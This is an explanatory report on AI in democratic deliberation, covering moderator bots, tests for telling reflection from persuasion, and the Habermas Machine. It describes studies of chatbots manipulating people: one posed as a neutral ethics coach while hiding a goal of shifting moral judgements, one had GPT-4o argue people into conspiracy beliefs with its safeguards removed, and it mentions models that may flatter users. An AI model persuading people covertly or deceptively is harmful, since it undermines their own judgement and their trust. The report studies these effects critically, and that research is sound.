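Groups with a moderator bot used about 8 to 13% more arguments. The bot had less effect as an ordinary participant, and in the second experiment that effect was not statistically significant, whether or not people knew it was an AI. Telling people that the moderator was an AI made no significant difference, which is encouraging for honest labelling, but the estimates are too uncertain to rule out a modest reduction in the moderator's effect.

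The gain was one or two arguments per group, and the bot had suggested three, so all of it could have come from people repeating or answering the bot's suggestions. Vuk and colleagues acknowledge this, but think the bot may also have prompted new ideas. They didn't measure whether people weighed the extra arguments well, or whether they looked for missing arguments themselves once they no longer had the bot.

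Participants also didn't find the discussion more inclusive. In the second experiment, most of the groups with a bot rated their discussion as less representative of different views, by up to 0.19 SD, and people felt they had less opportunity to contribute. The bot sometimes interrupted with an unrelated point. Its list of arguments also left out fringe opinions, so someone who held one could see the bot raise three mainstream arguments but not hers. In a discussion of the sea wall, the people who compiled the list would decide whether the bot ever brought up future generations.

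## How can reflection be told apart from persuasion?

Whoever decides which arguments an AI raises can influence what people conclude, even if every argument is sound. If a resident comes to support the sea wall after talking to a chatbot, her new rating of it alone can't show whether she reflected or the chatbot's developer persuaded her, so researchers need other evidence.

Reflection and persuasion can also happen together. A neighbour who campaigns for the wall is trying to persuade her, but she may still weigh what he says and change her mind for good reasons. Persuasion is a worry when a change of opinion depends more on the persuader's aims and technique than on her own judgement.

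### Four tests

The reasons test is whether a person's opinion changed because of reasons they can state. Asking them gives some evidence, but people can defend views they never held. In Hall's experiment, the researchers secretly reversed people's answers, and some people then argued for the reversed position. Researchers get better evidence by having the chatbot give no arguments. If people change their minds just as much without the arguments, the arguments didn't cause the change.

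To pass the fairness test, those reasons must be true and balanced. A chatbot could give the resident accurate figures about floods and still fail the test by never mentioning the hospital that the city could build instead.

The reversal test is whether the same tool would have moved her equally far in the other direction if its developer had wanted that. Researchers can't try both on the same person, so they have to randomly assign similar people to a version that argues for the wall or a version that argues against it. If support changes by F points with the version in favour and by A points with the version against, then:

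effect of the instructions = (F − A) / 2

shift whatever the instructions = (F + A) / 2

If support rises by 8 points with one version and falls by 8 with the other, the instructions account for all of the change. If it rises by 8 and falls by only 2, the instructions account for 5 points in each direction, and the other 3 are a shift towards the wall that occurs with both versions. That might be because the case for the wall is stronger.

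A tool can fail the reversal test even when its users reason well. There are good arguments for and against the sea wall, and a sensible person who hears only one side should move towards that side. But a failure shows that the outcome depends on who writes the instructions.

The disclosure test is to tell a user how her new opinion came about, including any goal the developer gave the chatbot, and see whether she still endorses the opinion. This test can also mislead. She might keep the opinion because she has grown attached to it, or reject a good argument because she resents having been tricked.

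### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes a way to judge a chatbot's influence without deciding which opinions are right. It compares how chatbots change people's opinions with how deliberative polls changed opinions on the same proposals. People who disagree about a policy can still accept a deliberative poll as fair, because participants get balanced material, question competing experts and talk to people who disagree with them. Similar changes in opinion are some evidence that the chatbot's influence is legitimate, while a large difference is a reason to investigate.

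The benchmark uses four American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, that covered 65 proposals on taxes and benefits, voting, climate and energy, and the design of AI chatbots. In a preregistered experiment, 4,088 Americans each rated the proposals on one of 12 topics, using a 0-to-10 scale, before and after talking to one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). A randomly chosen three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest talked about travel.

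The *DeliberationBench* researchers wanted to measure how the models behave by default. According to the paper's supplement, their only instruction to a model discussing a policy was to keep its name and developer secret. They encouraged participants to explore their own views and treat the chatbot as a discussion partner.

About 44% of those who discussed a policy said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chats. This link was statistically significant for the political proposals (p = 0.02) and the proposals about chatbots (p = 0.01). It was not detectable among people who had talked about travel, so simply using a chatbot doesn't explain it.

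However, the chats did not bring participants' views closer together. The standard deviation of their answers rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The rise was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07), so the policy discussions may not have caused it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points in the polls but did not detectably change after the chats.

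Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, though the study didn't test this. Poll participants also talk directly to people who disagree with them, which nobody does alone with a chatbot. Disagreement also grew on many questions in Stanford's 2022 poll with Meta, so a wider spread of opinion isn't necessarily a bad sign. But it suggests that the chats and the polls worked differently, even where average opinion moved the same way.

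The choice of model made little difference to people's opinions, although they found some models much more compelling and enjoyable than others. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who worries that each developer's tool will push its users towards a different answer. But only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could easily have missed modest differences. All six models might also have similar biases, and Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier research that found this across models for political bias.

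Hewitt and colleagues warn developers against training models to score well on the benchmark. The benchmark compares results, so a chatbot could produce the same average shift as a poll in a very different way. A developer who trained a model to match the polls might end up with one that flatters users or wears them down until they give the expected answers. The polls can also be wrong or out of date, and experts choose what goes into the briefings. When a chatbot and a poll differ sharply, Hewitt and colleagues would examine the case individually, because the chatbot's influence might be the better one.

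### A neutral coach with a hidden goal

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot to push each person's moral ratings in a set direction while acting as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". They hid this goal from the people who used the chatbot.

The participants were 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight events, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the event again. Four conversations were about the event, and four were about neutral topics such as cats and dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all the events again.

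When someone's first rating was above 5, the chatbot emphasised mitigating factors, such as the pressure the wrongdoer was under. When the rating was below 5, it emphasised aggravating factors, such as harm the wrongdoer should have foreseen. When the rating was exactly 5, it chose at random which kind to emphasise. The chatbot made these points mostly through questions and comparisons, so a user might not have been able to tell it from a Socratic assistant with no goal.

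| Chatbot's goal | People | First rating | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter judgement | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| More lenient judgement | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| None (neutral topic) | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Teng and colleagues report effects of about 0.7 to 1.6 SD right after the conversations. These figures look very large partly because the first ratings in each group were close together, since all were on the same side of the scale. A fall of half a point therefore equals 0.83 SD. They also say the effects grew over the two weeks, but the final ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the conversations.

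Some of the lasting change might have happened anyway. People who give an extreme rating tend to give a more moderate one next time, and the chatbot always pushed people towards the middle. To check for this, Teng and colleagues looked separately at the high and low ratings that were followed by a neutral chat. Right after the chats, neither group had changed significantly, so the immediate effect looks real. Two weeks later, the high ratings had fallen even though nobody had argued for leniency.

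The study seems to show that one chatbot can move people in either direction, but it didn't fully run the reversal test, because the chatbot never tried to make harsh judgments harsher. Someone who rates a wrong at 8 might well soften after hearing about mitigating factors in an honest discussion, too. To run the test properly, the researchers would have had to choose the direction at random for every event.

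It is also unclear how much people's moral views really changed. After the chatbot argued for leniency, participants rated the wrongs as less immoral but did not want significantly lighter punishments. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions targeted only the immorality ratings, and that psychologists treat punishment as a separate response.

Participants found the two kinds of chatbot about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That is indirect evidence, because people can like someone they know is trying to persuade them.

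### DebunkBot and conspiracy theories

Persuasion about conspiracy theories is easier to judge because there are usually facts to check. The chatbot DebunkBot argues against a theory by responding to the user's own reasons for believing it. According to Popular Science's *How an AI ‘debunkbot’ can change a conspiracy theorist’s mind*, the original 2024 experiments reduced belief by an average of 16.8 points out of 100, and most of that change remained two months later.

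*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on theories that were only days old. The participants were 472 American adults who suspected a conspiracy after the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 who suspected one after the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They talked to the debunking chatbot, read a list of known facts or chatted with an AI about something unrelated. In both experiments, the debunking chatbot reduced belief in the participant's own theory by about 7 points more than the unrelated chat did (0.38 and 0.37 SD), and by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the list of facts did.

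Little was known about Trump's attacker at the time, so the chatbot had few facts to offer. It relied less on evidence than it did in conversations about older conspiracy theories, and more on urging caution and asking questions. If people had picked up these habits, they might have been slower to suspect a conspiracy the next time something happened.

The evidence that the chatbot affected beliefs about later events is mixed. Two months later, people who had used it had about half the odds of believing that the truth about a second assassination attempt on Trump would stay hidden. The follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no detectable effect on beliefs about a church shooting, although belief in conspiracies in general was 3.3 points lower (p = 0.044).

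In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran something close to the reasons test. In two experiments with 2,193 adults, they changed one feature of the debunking conversation at a time. The chatbot worked about as well when they told it to inform people instead of persuading them, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. The effect shrank substantially only when they told it to persuade without facts or arguments.

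Two other results suggest that people were not simply deferring to a machine they thought was neutral. Costello and colleagues warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds, and the warning did not noticeably weaken the effect. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found no significant difference between participants who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to a human expert.

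But people also respond to bad evidence. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), 2,724 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which the researchers told to argue for or against the theory. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief as effectively as it lowered belief. People also rated the model more positively when it argued for the theory, and their trust in AI increased more.

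The method therefore fails the reversal test, and the two versions differ in whether what they say is true. Popular Science reports that when people in the original experiments named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's mind-control programme MKUltra, DebunkBot confirmed it. Someone who gives up a false belief after talking to DebunkBot has probably responded to good evidence, but she might have found a dishonest chatbot just as convincing.

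### Outarguing experts

Most political opinions involve both facts and values. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, an AI or a person argued for one of ten British policies by text chat, and participants were not told which they were talking to.

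The AI changed opinions by 8.2 percentage points more than ordinary people did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. It changed them by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had chosen the policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

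The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but they still couldn't match the AI. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37.

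Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. People were also poor at spotting falsehoods. How strongly they felt that a persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

These results don't settle the reasons test, because more claims could persuade more people in several ways. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. In either case, people could still be weighing reasons. But they might also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

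In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence. So what people do can show whether they mean what they say, but not that they reached their view by reflection.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect an effect from human persuaders. They also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. But people can forget good arguments too, so the fading doesn't prove that participants hadn't reflected.

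### Which tests the evidence can decide

The experiments leave many of the tests undecided:

| | Reasons | Fairness | Reversal | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | Not tested | Indirect support from the polls | Not tested | Not tested |
| Teng and colleagues | Not tested | Failed | Unclear | Not tested |
| DebunkBot | Passed | Probably passed | Failed by a similar chatbot | Advance warning only |
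| Hackenburg and colleagues | Unclear | Failed | Not tested | Not tested |

DebunkBot does best, even though it argued for only one side, because balance matters less when the other side is false. But its results may be a poor guide to value choices. Its effect depended on facts and arguments, whereas in the experiment on ChatGPT's moral advice, people followed the advice just as readily when it came without reasons. A chatbot might therefore pass the reasons test on conspiracy theories but fail it on the sea wall.

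Fairness is the hardest of the four to test on a value question, because fact-checkers can verify what a chatbot says about floods but not how much of the conversation it should have spent on people who aren't born yet. The other three tests don't require anyone to agree on the right answer first. Disclosure would probably be the easiest to add to an existing trial. After the session, researchers could show the resident the chatbot's instructions and the strongest points it had left out, then ask her to rate the wall again.

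A chatbot without a goal, like the one Li and colleagues instructed not to persuade, has no instructions to reverse. Its choice of examples could still steer people, and researchers could test for that. One version might start by asking residents about the city that buries toxic waste, and another about the couple who decide not to have children. If the two groups still disagreed about the wall after considering both examples, the chatbot's opening question would have influenced their answers.

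## Can AI-moderated deliberation reach many people and keep its quality?

Software has fewer chances to steer people towards an answer if it only runs the discussion and leaves the arguing to them. Stanford University has built a platform that does this for deliberative polls. In the best experiment so far, people who used it changed their opinions about as much as people in groups with human moderators. Automated moderation lets far more people take part, but it may not give them more influence over decisions or more practice at running a discussion themselves.

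### How a discussion works on the Stanford platform

James Fishkin introduced deliberative polls in the 1990s, with a trained moderator in each small group. Alice Siu of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab explains in the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Better than Human* (2025) that moderators vary in quality, and some still add their own opinions after a lot of training. Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong automated the moderator's job for video calls of about 8 to 15 people, as they describe in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026).

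If a city used the platform to discuss the sea wall, a session would go roughly like this:

1. As residents log in, the platform picks from them at random to fill one virtual room after another. They watch the instructions and introduce themselves.
2. A recording introduces the first proposal, and the screen shows arguments for and against it that the organisers have checked in advance.
3. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button and joins a queue that everyone can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds. Others can break in for 15 seconds if something is urgent, such as a sound problem.
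4. If nobody speaks for 20 seconds, everyone gets a prompt. A resident who has been silent for about three minutes gets one of her own, which might ask what she thinks of an argument the group has barely discussed.
5. Anyone can suggest moving on to the next proposal. The group votes privately, and the suggestion passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two in favour. A group that overruns its time by 20% has to move on anyway.
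6. In the last 15 minutes, residents write questions for a panel of experts, help each other improve them, and choose two to submit.

If someone seems abusive, the platform asks the others in the room whether they agree and passes the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do. In an early version, described in Stanford HAI's *A Moderator ChatBot for Civic Discourse* (2020), a majority of listeners could cut the speaker off for a few minutes. A human moderator would find it hard to ask everyone privately whether a remark was offensive. But Goel, one of the developers, points out in the same piece that a human can read body language and sense tension in the room, which the software can't.

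### Which parts use AI

Stanford's researchers call the platform "AI-assisted", but most of the moderation follows fixed rules:

| Task | How the platform does it |
|---|---|
| Giving turns, keeping time, moving on | Queues, clocks and votes, without AI |
| Prompting silent people | A timer sends a prewritten message. AI tracks which arguments the group has neglected, and some messages mention one |
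| Transcribing speech | Speech recognition |
| Detecting abuse | A list of words, and an AI model that scores the transcript for toxicity |
| Choosing questions for the experts | AI groups similar questions from all the rooms, and can write one question to represent each group |

AI transcribes and classifies what people say during the discussion but doesn't write anything for them to read. Gelauff and colleagues use generative AI mainly before and after the discussion, to draft agendas that human experts check and to combine the rooms' questions. The platform Deliberation.io gives AI a larger role. When residents of Washington, D.C. used it in 2025 to discuss AI in education, an AI agent wrote follow-up questions to keep the discussion going, according to The Stanford Daily's *HAI’s Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (2025).

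Stanford's platform uses AI in a more limited way and leaves the reasoning to the participants. They also have to deal with each other's mistakes, because moderators of deliberative polls are told not to correct false statements, and the platform doesn't correct them either. If a resident says the sea wall would save 9,000 lives when the engineers' estimate is 900, the group may believe her unless someone else notices or the briefing gives the right figure.

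The speaking queue also has drawbacks. At an ordinary pace, a person can say about 110 words in 45 seconds. A resident may have to wait three minutes to answer an objection if four people are ahead of her, and by then the others may have changed the subject. In an hour-long session, the questions for the experts take 15 minutes and the instructions about five, so each member of a group of ten has about four minutes to speak.

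Equal speaking time also doesn't guarantee equal influence. Yen-Ting Hsu, who organises deliberations in Taiwan, told the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's audience that people with more cultural capital can make a persuasive case faster. He thinks moderating is partly an art of showing understanding and encouragement. Siu accepted that the platform doesn't yet address differences in how well people express themselves.

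### America in One Room

The most ambitious test of the platform's effect on opinions was America in One Room: Climate and Energy, a national deliberative poll in September 2021. The 962 participants, chosen to represent the American public, discussed climate policy in 104 groups and questioned panels of experts. A control group of 661 people answered almost the same surveys without deliberating.

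Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 policy questions, nearly always towards doing more about climate change. Participants changed significantly compared with the control group on 22 of the 27 questions on which Democrats and Republicans had been especially far apart.

The parties also moved closer together. Republican support for climate action rose from around 35% to 55% or more on many questions, and Democrats became more willing to include new nuclear power plants in the energy supply. But most Republicans still had doubts about a firm 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and gas.

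The researchers counted polarization as lower whenever the parties' average positions got closer, even if only one party had moved. Most of the movement came from Republicans, so the event may have persuaded them instead of helping them to reflect. The briefing materials and expert panels were meant to be balanced, which counts against this. People who came to agree more with factual statements about climate change, or to worry more about it, also tended to move further on policy. This suggests that their reasons had changed along with their conclusions, but it doesn't show which changed first.

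The control group was a separate sample from the same survey panel. People who agree to spend a weekend discussing energy may be more open to changing their minds than people who only agree to fill in questionnaires. The event also had no groups with human moderators, so we can't tell whether the automation helped or hindered.

### A year later

The researchers surveyed both groups again in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections. Among people who had deliberated, those who considered climate more important to their vote were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress. The control group showed hardly any such link. They found no similar difference between the groups for crime, which the event hadn't covered. The researchers conclude that deliberation had made people more likely to vote according to their views on policy.

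That would be an unusually lasting effect for a weekend's discussion. But people rated the importance of climate in the same survey in which they gave their preference for Congress, so the event might only have taught Democrats to name climate as a priority, without affecting how anyone decided to vote. The survey also measured intentions and preferences, not whether people could reason better about an issue they had never discussed.

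### Comparing automated and human moderators

A Finnish experiment comes closest to showing what automation changes. *Good deliberation regardless of mode*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, reports on 671 people who were randomly assigned to deliberate in person with a human moderator, on Zoom with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without a human moderator. They all met in groups of about ten, received the same briefing materials and could question experts. They discussed four proposals from citizens, two about drug policy and two about fuel prices and taxes.

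People learned about the issues in all three conditions. Their opinions moved in the same direction and became less polarized. Opinions changed slightly more in some conditions than in others, but the researchers concluded that the type of moderation made no difference overall.

This is good evidence that automated moderation does no great harm, but with an average of about 224 people per condition, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Only about 2% of the 30,000 randomly sampled Finns took part, and they may have been unusually comfortable discussing politics. Less confident people might need a human moderator more.

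A more basic limitation is that moderators in deliberative polls do very little. They keep time and encourage quiet people to speak, but they may not give opinions, ask for a show of hands or push for agreement. Software could match them at this and still do badly in a citizens' assembly, where a facilitator has to help a group write joint recommendations.

Results from other countries are similar but less clear. Gelauff and colleagues report that the Finnish findings mostly held up in a randomized experiment in Nepal, where the platform used only audio. In April 2020, 157 people used the platform to discuss solar power in Tokyo. They were about as satisfied as people at an earlier in-person event in Japan, and there were early signs that men and women took part more equally. But the researchers didn't assign people at random to the two events. Siu and Wakao's *Effectiveness of Deliberation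 Using AI-Assisted Online Platform* similarly compares the Tokyo transcripts with those of an in-person poll from 2012. That poll was about national energy policy and took place the year after the Fukushima disaster, so people might have talked differently regardless of who moderated.

Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* reports a 2025 British trial in which participants rated the quality of deliberation about the same online as in person. Nesta, a research foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to online or in-person workshops about AI in public services, with human facilitators throughout. Participants' attitudes moved about equally far in both formats, though they enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more (9.26 out of 10, against 8.75 online). The average quality rating was 4.76 out of 5, which left little room for either format to score higher.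 Nesta was testing its own platform and sells this kind of work.

### Who would agree to take part

AI-moderated deliberation can only help people who agree to take part. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, surveyed 1,850 people in Germany about tasks such as summarising a discussion, checking facts or stopping disruptions. Each person read descriptions of six tasks. AI did three of them, chosen at random, and a human did the other three.

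People were less interested in joining a deliberation when AI moderated it, by 0.30 points on the survey's scale, or about 0.15 SD. They also expected the deliberation to be worse, by about 0.22 SD. Both effects were small and concentrated among people who saw few benefits or many risks in AI. People with a favourable view of AI showed little or no reluctance.

An AI-moderated event could be less representative than its organisers realise. A sample can have the right mix of ages, regions and education levels and still be missing many people who distrust AI. The problem would be worst in a deliberation about AI, which is a common subject on the Stanford platform. The participants might reach a thoughtful conclusion that the wider public would have rejected after the same discussion.

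People's objections also depended on the task. They were especially wary of AI summarising and organising arguments, which many researchers consider its most promising use in deliberation. But they objected no more to AI checking facts than to a human doing so, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is less suited to that task.

The survey described hypothetical events, and people might become less wary after trying a real one. Still, most people have to decide whether to accept an invitation before trying one. Organisers could probably reassure some of them by explaining exactly what the AI does. For example, a sceptic might be relieved to learn that the "AI-assisted" moderator on the Stanford platform mostly times speakers and manages the queue to speak.

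### AI helpers in citizens' assemblies

AI can also help the members of an assembly even when people run the discussion. *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens' Assembly* (Blank, 2026) describes a chatbot that researchers at the University of Wuppertal built for an assembly on democratic participation in a mid-sized German town. Members could ask the chatbot questions whenever they liked, and its database contained the information experts had given the assembly.

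Such a chatbot could help someone who missed a point or is embarrassed to ask in front of the group. But the others don't hear a question she asks in private. If she asked aloud what a discount rate was, several of them might realise they didn't know either.

An experiment with about 400 Finnish students in spring 2026 could help show which uses of AI are worthwhile. In *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes*, Jäske, Kulha and colleagues separately varied whether groups used AI to learn about the topic and whether they used it to bring different viewpoints together, so they can tell whether AI helps with one task but harms the other. The published abstracts of the Finnish and German studies describe their methods but not their findings.

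### What grows with scale

Between 2018 and 2025, more than 30,000 people took part in discussions on the Stanford platform. The largest event was the December 2022 poll with Meta on virtual reality, which brought together 7,863 people, speaking 19 languages, in 890 rooms. Goyal and colleagues found slightly more opinion mixing in this poll than in the control group. The event was very large for a deliberative poll, but still far from the hundreds of thousands of simultaneous groups that Siu told Stanford HAI she dreams of.

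Adding participants does little to improve a deliberative poll as a measure of informed public opinion. The margin of error is about 3 percentage points for a simple random sample of 962 people and about 1 point for 7,863, a difference that would rarely change a government's decision. The better reason to involve more people is that the participants may benefit.

Meeting online saves organisers the cost of travel, venues and catering, and automation saves them from training a moderator for each group. Gelauff and colleagues don't estimate the savings. Organisers still have to recruit and often pay participants, and they need staff to watch for abuse and help with technical problems. Some participants also need a quiet room or a better internet connection.

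People can also drop out of an online event more easily. At the largest one, participants spent an average of about 2.4 of the five scheduled hours in the rooms. This average includes everyone assigned to a room, even people who left almost immediately. Still, it shows that the number of participants can exaggerate how much deliberation took place.

### What may not grow

Experts don't have more time to answer questions when more people take part. If ten rooms each submit two questions, a panel might answer most of the 20, but 200 rooms would submit 400, and most rooms wouldn't hear theirs answered. The platform's AI can combine similar questions, but a concern that only one room raised may not resemble any of the others. Participants in larger events therefore depend more on the person or AI that sorts the questions.

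Governments may not be able to use the results either. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) argues that public institutions lack the staff, procurement rules and technical knowledge to oversee AI in deliberation. People also need to be able to trace how their contributions affected a decision, which gets harder when AI condenses thousands of them into a short report. In one of Weinberg's hypotheticals, 200 of 10,000 comments on a transport plan discuss how it would affect an immigrant neighbourhood, and in a summary they are grouped under "community impact".

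AI has helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, work through more than 4,000 long responses from residents about a disputed land-use issue. Reading the responses faster may give residents a better chance of being heard, but it doesn't give them practice at answering each other.

People may also get less practice at facilitating. Chwalisz and colleagues count facilitation among the seven capacities that assemblies exercise, and people who learn to draw out a quiet neighbour or calm an argument can use that skill at work or in a family dispute. An event with 104 groups would normally need dozens of trained moderators, but on the platform a few supervisors can watch over all the groups while software prompts silent members to speak.

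Gelauff and colleagues hope that groups without a moderator will take more responsibility for the discussion. Voting on when to move on does give participants some responsibility. But if the platform notices when someone has been left out, participants don't have to, so they could become better at discussing policy but worse at running a meeting. Researchers could test this by having repeat users of the platform discuss an unfamiliar issue around a table, and comparing them with people whose earlier groups had a human moderator or none.

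## What happens when an AI writes the group's common position?

On the Stanford platform, software times the speakers while people argue. An AI can do much more by reading what each member thinks and writing a position for the whole group. In the best-known test, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, and their views moved closer together. But the participants never spoke to each other, so they had little practice at answering someone who disagreed.

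### How the Habermas Machine works

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a system built mainly at Google DeepMind and named after the philosopher whose account of fair argument also inspired the DQI. One of its two language models writes possible statements for the group, and the other predicts how each member would rank them.

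If five residents used it to decide between the sea wall and the hospital, they would go through these steps:

1. Each resident spends five minutes writing down her opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. The first model reads all five opinions and writes a number of candidate statements, perhaps 32, that combine them in different ways.
3. The second model predicts from each resident's opinion how she would rank the candidates.
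4. The system counts the predicted rankings as votes and shows the residents the statements that do best.
5. The residents rank these statements themselves, and the winner becomes the group's first draft.
6. Each resident writes a private critique of the draft. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements, which the residents rank again.
7. The residents choose between the first draft and the winning revision.

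The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

### How five rankings become one statement

The system counts the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares the statements two at a time. Suppose the candidate statements are (A) the city should build the wall now, (B) the city should build the hospital now and reserve land for a wall, and (C) the city should build the hospital and drop the wall.

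| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | A | B | C |
| Two | C | B | A |
| One | B | A | C |

B wins because three of the five residents prefer it to A and three prefer it to C. If only first choices counted, B would come last with one vote, and A and C would tie with two each. When no statement beats all the others, the Schulze method compares chains of victories, judging each chain by its narrowest victory.

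The method also prevents similar statements from splitting the vote, which is useful because a language model can easily write the same statement twice in different words. If the model added a reworded version of A and only first choices were counted, A's two supporters might split between the versions, letting C win. In the pairwise comparisons, B would still beat both versions by three to two.

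A single wrong prediction can change the result. If the second model predicted that the fifth resident would rank A first, B second and C third, A would beat both B and C three to two. The residents can correct such a mistake with their own rankings, but only if B is among the statements they see.

Rankings also leave out how strongly people feel. Someone who can barely tolerate B counts the same as someone who likes it almost as much as her first choice. An earlier version of the system, from 2022, combined predicted levels of agreement instead. That accounts for strength of feeling, but people can gain influence by exaggerating.

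### The AI's statements against human ones

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, who discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. In one experiment, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each as the mediator. They trained the mediators to write group statements and promised them a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The groups chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

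This is a modest advantage over people who were not professional mediators and had no chance to revise their statements after critiques. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and people tended to prefer longer ones. But people still agreed more with the AI's statements when Tessler and colleagues controlled for length.

The critiques seem to have improved the statements. In three further sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the first draft between 64% and 68% of the time. They might have liked the revision just because they had put more work into it, so the researchers had 245 people write critiques and then rank revised statements, only some of which took the critiques into account. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that did.

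### Movement of opinion

The researchers checked whether groups became less divided by subtracting the smaller side's share from the larger side's. A group of five that splits three to two scores 20 percentage points (60% minus 40%). If one person switches to the larger side, the score rises to 60 (80% minus 20%).

Groups were less divided after using the Habermas Machine, and support for the majority's position had grown. Groups whose members exchanged opinions without a mediator did not converge like this, so learning what the others think probably isn't the whole explanation. A statement presented as everyone's view might put more pressure on a dissenter than a list of opinions does, although participants almost never reported unwanted pressure.

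The researchers repeated the test in a virtual citizens' assembly. The Sortition Foundation selected its 200 members to represent the UK population, according to Data Phoenix's *DeepMind researchers trained an AI to see if it could mediate discussions*. The earlier results held up, and the separate groups tended to move in the same direction on controversial issues. Good arguments could produce that pattern, but so could a bias shared by all the statements. Tessler and colleagues found no link between bias in the statements and the changes in opinion.

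Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements. MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suspect that people rated the AI well partly because they thought it was objective. That trust may be misplaced, since people made the system's design choices, such as how to count the rankings. Researchers could test this by telling randomly chosen groups that a person had written the same statement.

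### Fairness to minority opinions

Tessler and colleagues also used text embeddings to measure how much the minority in each group contributed to the statement. Embeddings turn texts into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. In the first drafts, the minority's influence roughly matched its size, so one dissenter in a group of five would account for about a fifth. After the critiques, the minority's influence exceeded its share of the group. This may be because people in the minority criticised the first draft and the revision gave their objections more space, according to Data Phoenix.

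This is better than one might expect, since Enríquez and colleagues note that language models often underrepresent minority viewpoints. The critiques may explain it, because they let people in the minority object to the draft. Those people have no such chance if a city simply asks a chatbot to summarise thousands of comments.

But dissenters can influence the text without influencing the decision, since a statement could discuss their concerns at length and then recommend what the majority already wanted. When 155 outside raters compared the AI's statements with the human mediators', they thought the AI's captured the majority's view better. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

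### What remained unsolved in 2026

The experiments used a language model that is several generations old. Newer models might write better statements, but many of the problems have little to do with writing. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses what someone would have to solve before using such a system for real decisions.

Scale is one of the problems, because the experiments covered groups of about five. A statement meant to satisfy a thousand people might be too bland to be useful, and it would be hard to check for opinions the AI had invented. The researchers suggest dividing a thousand residents into 100 tables of ten. The system would write a statement for each table, combine these in sets of ten, and then combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage. However, an unusual view held by one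 person at each table could disappear at the first stage, even though 100 people shared it.

The predictions may also be less accurate for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English or find it hard to express themselves. Tessler and colleagues propose showing people the system's predictions so they can correct them, but correcting a predicted ranking of 32 statements would take much longer than writing a short opinion.

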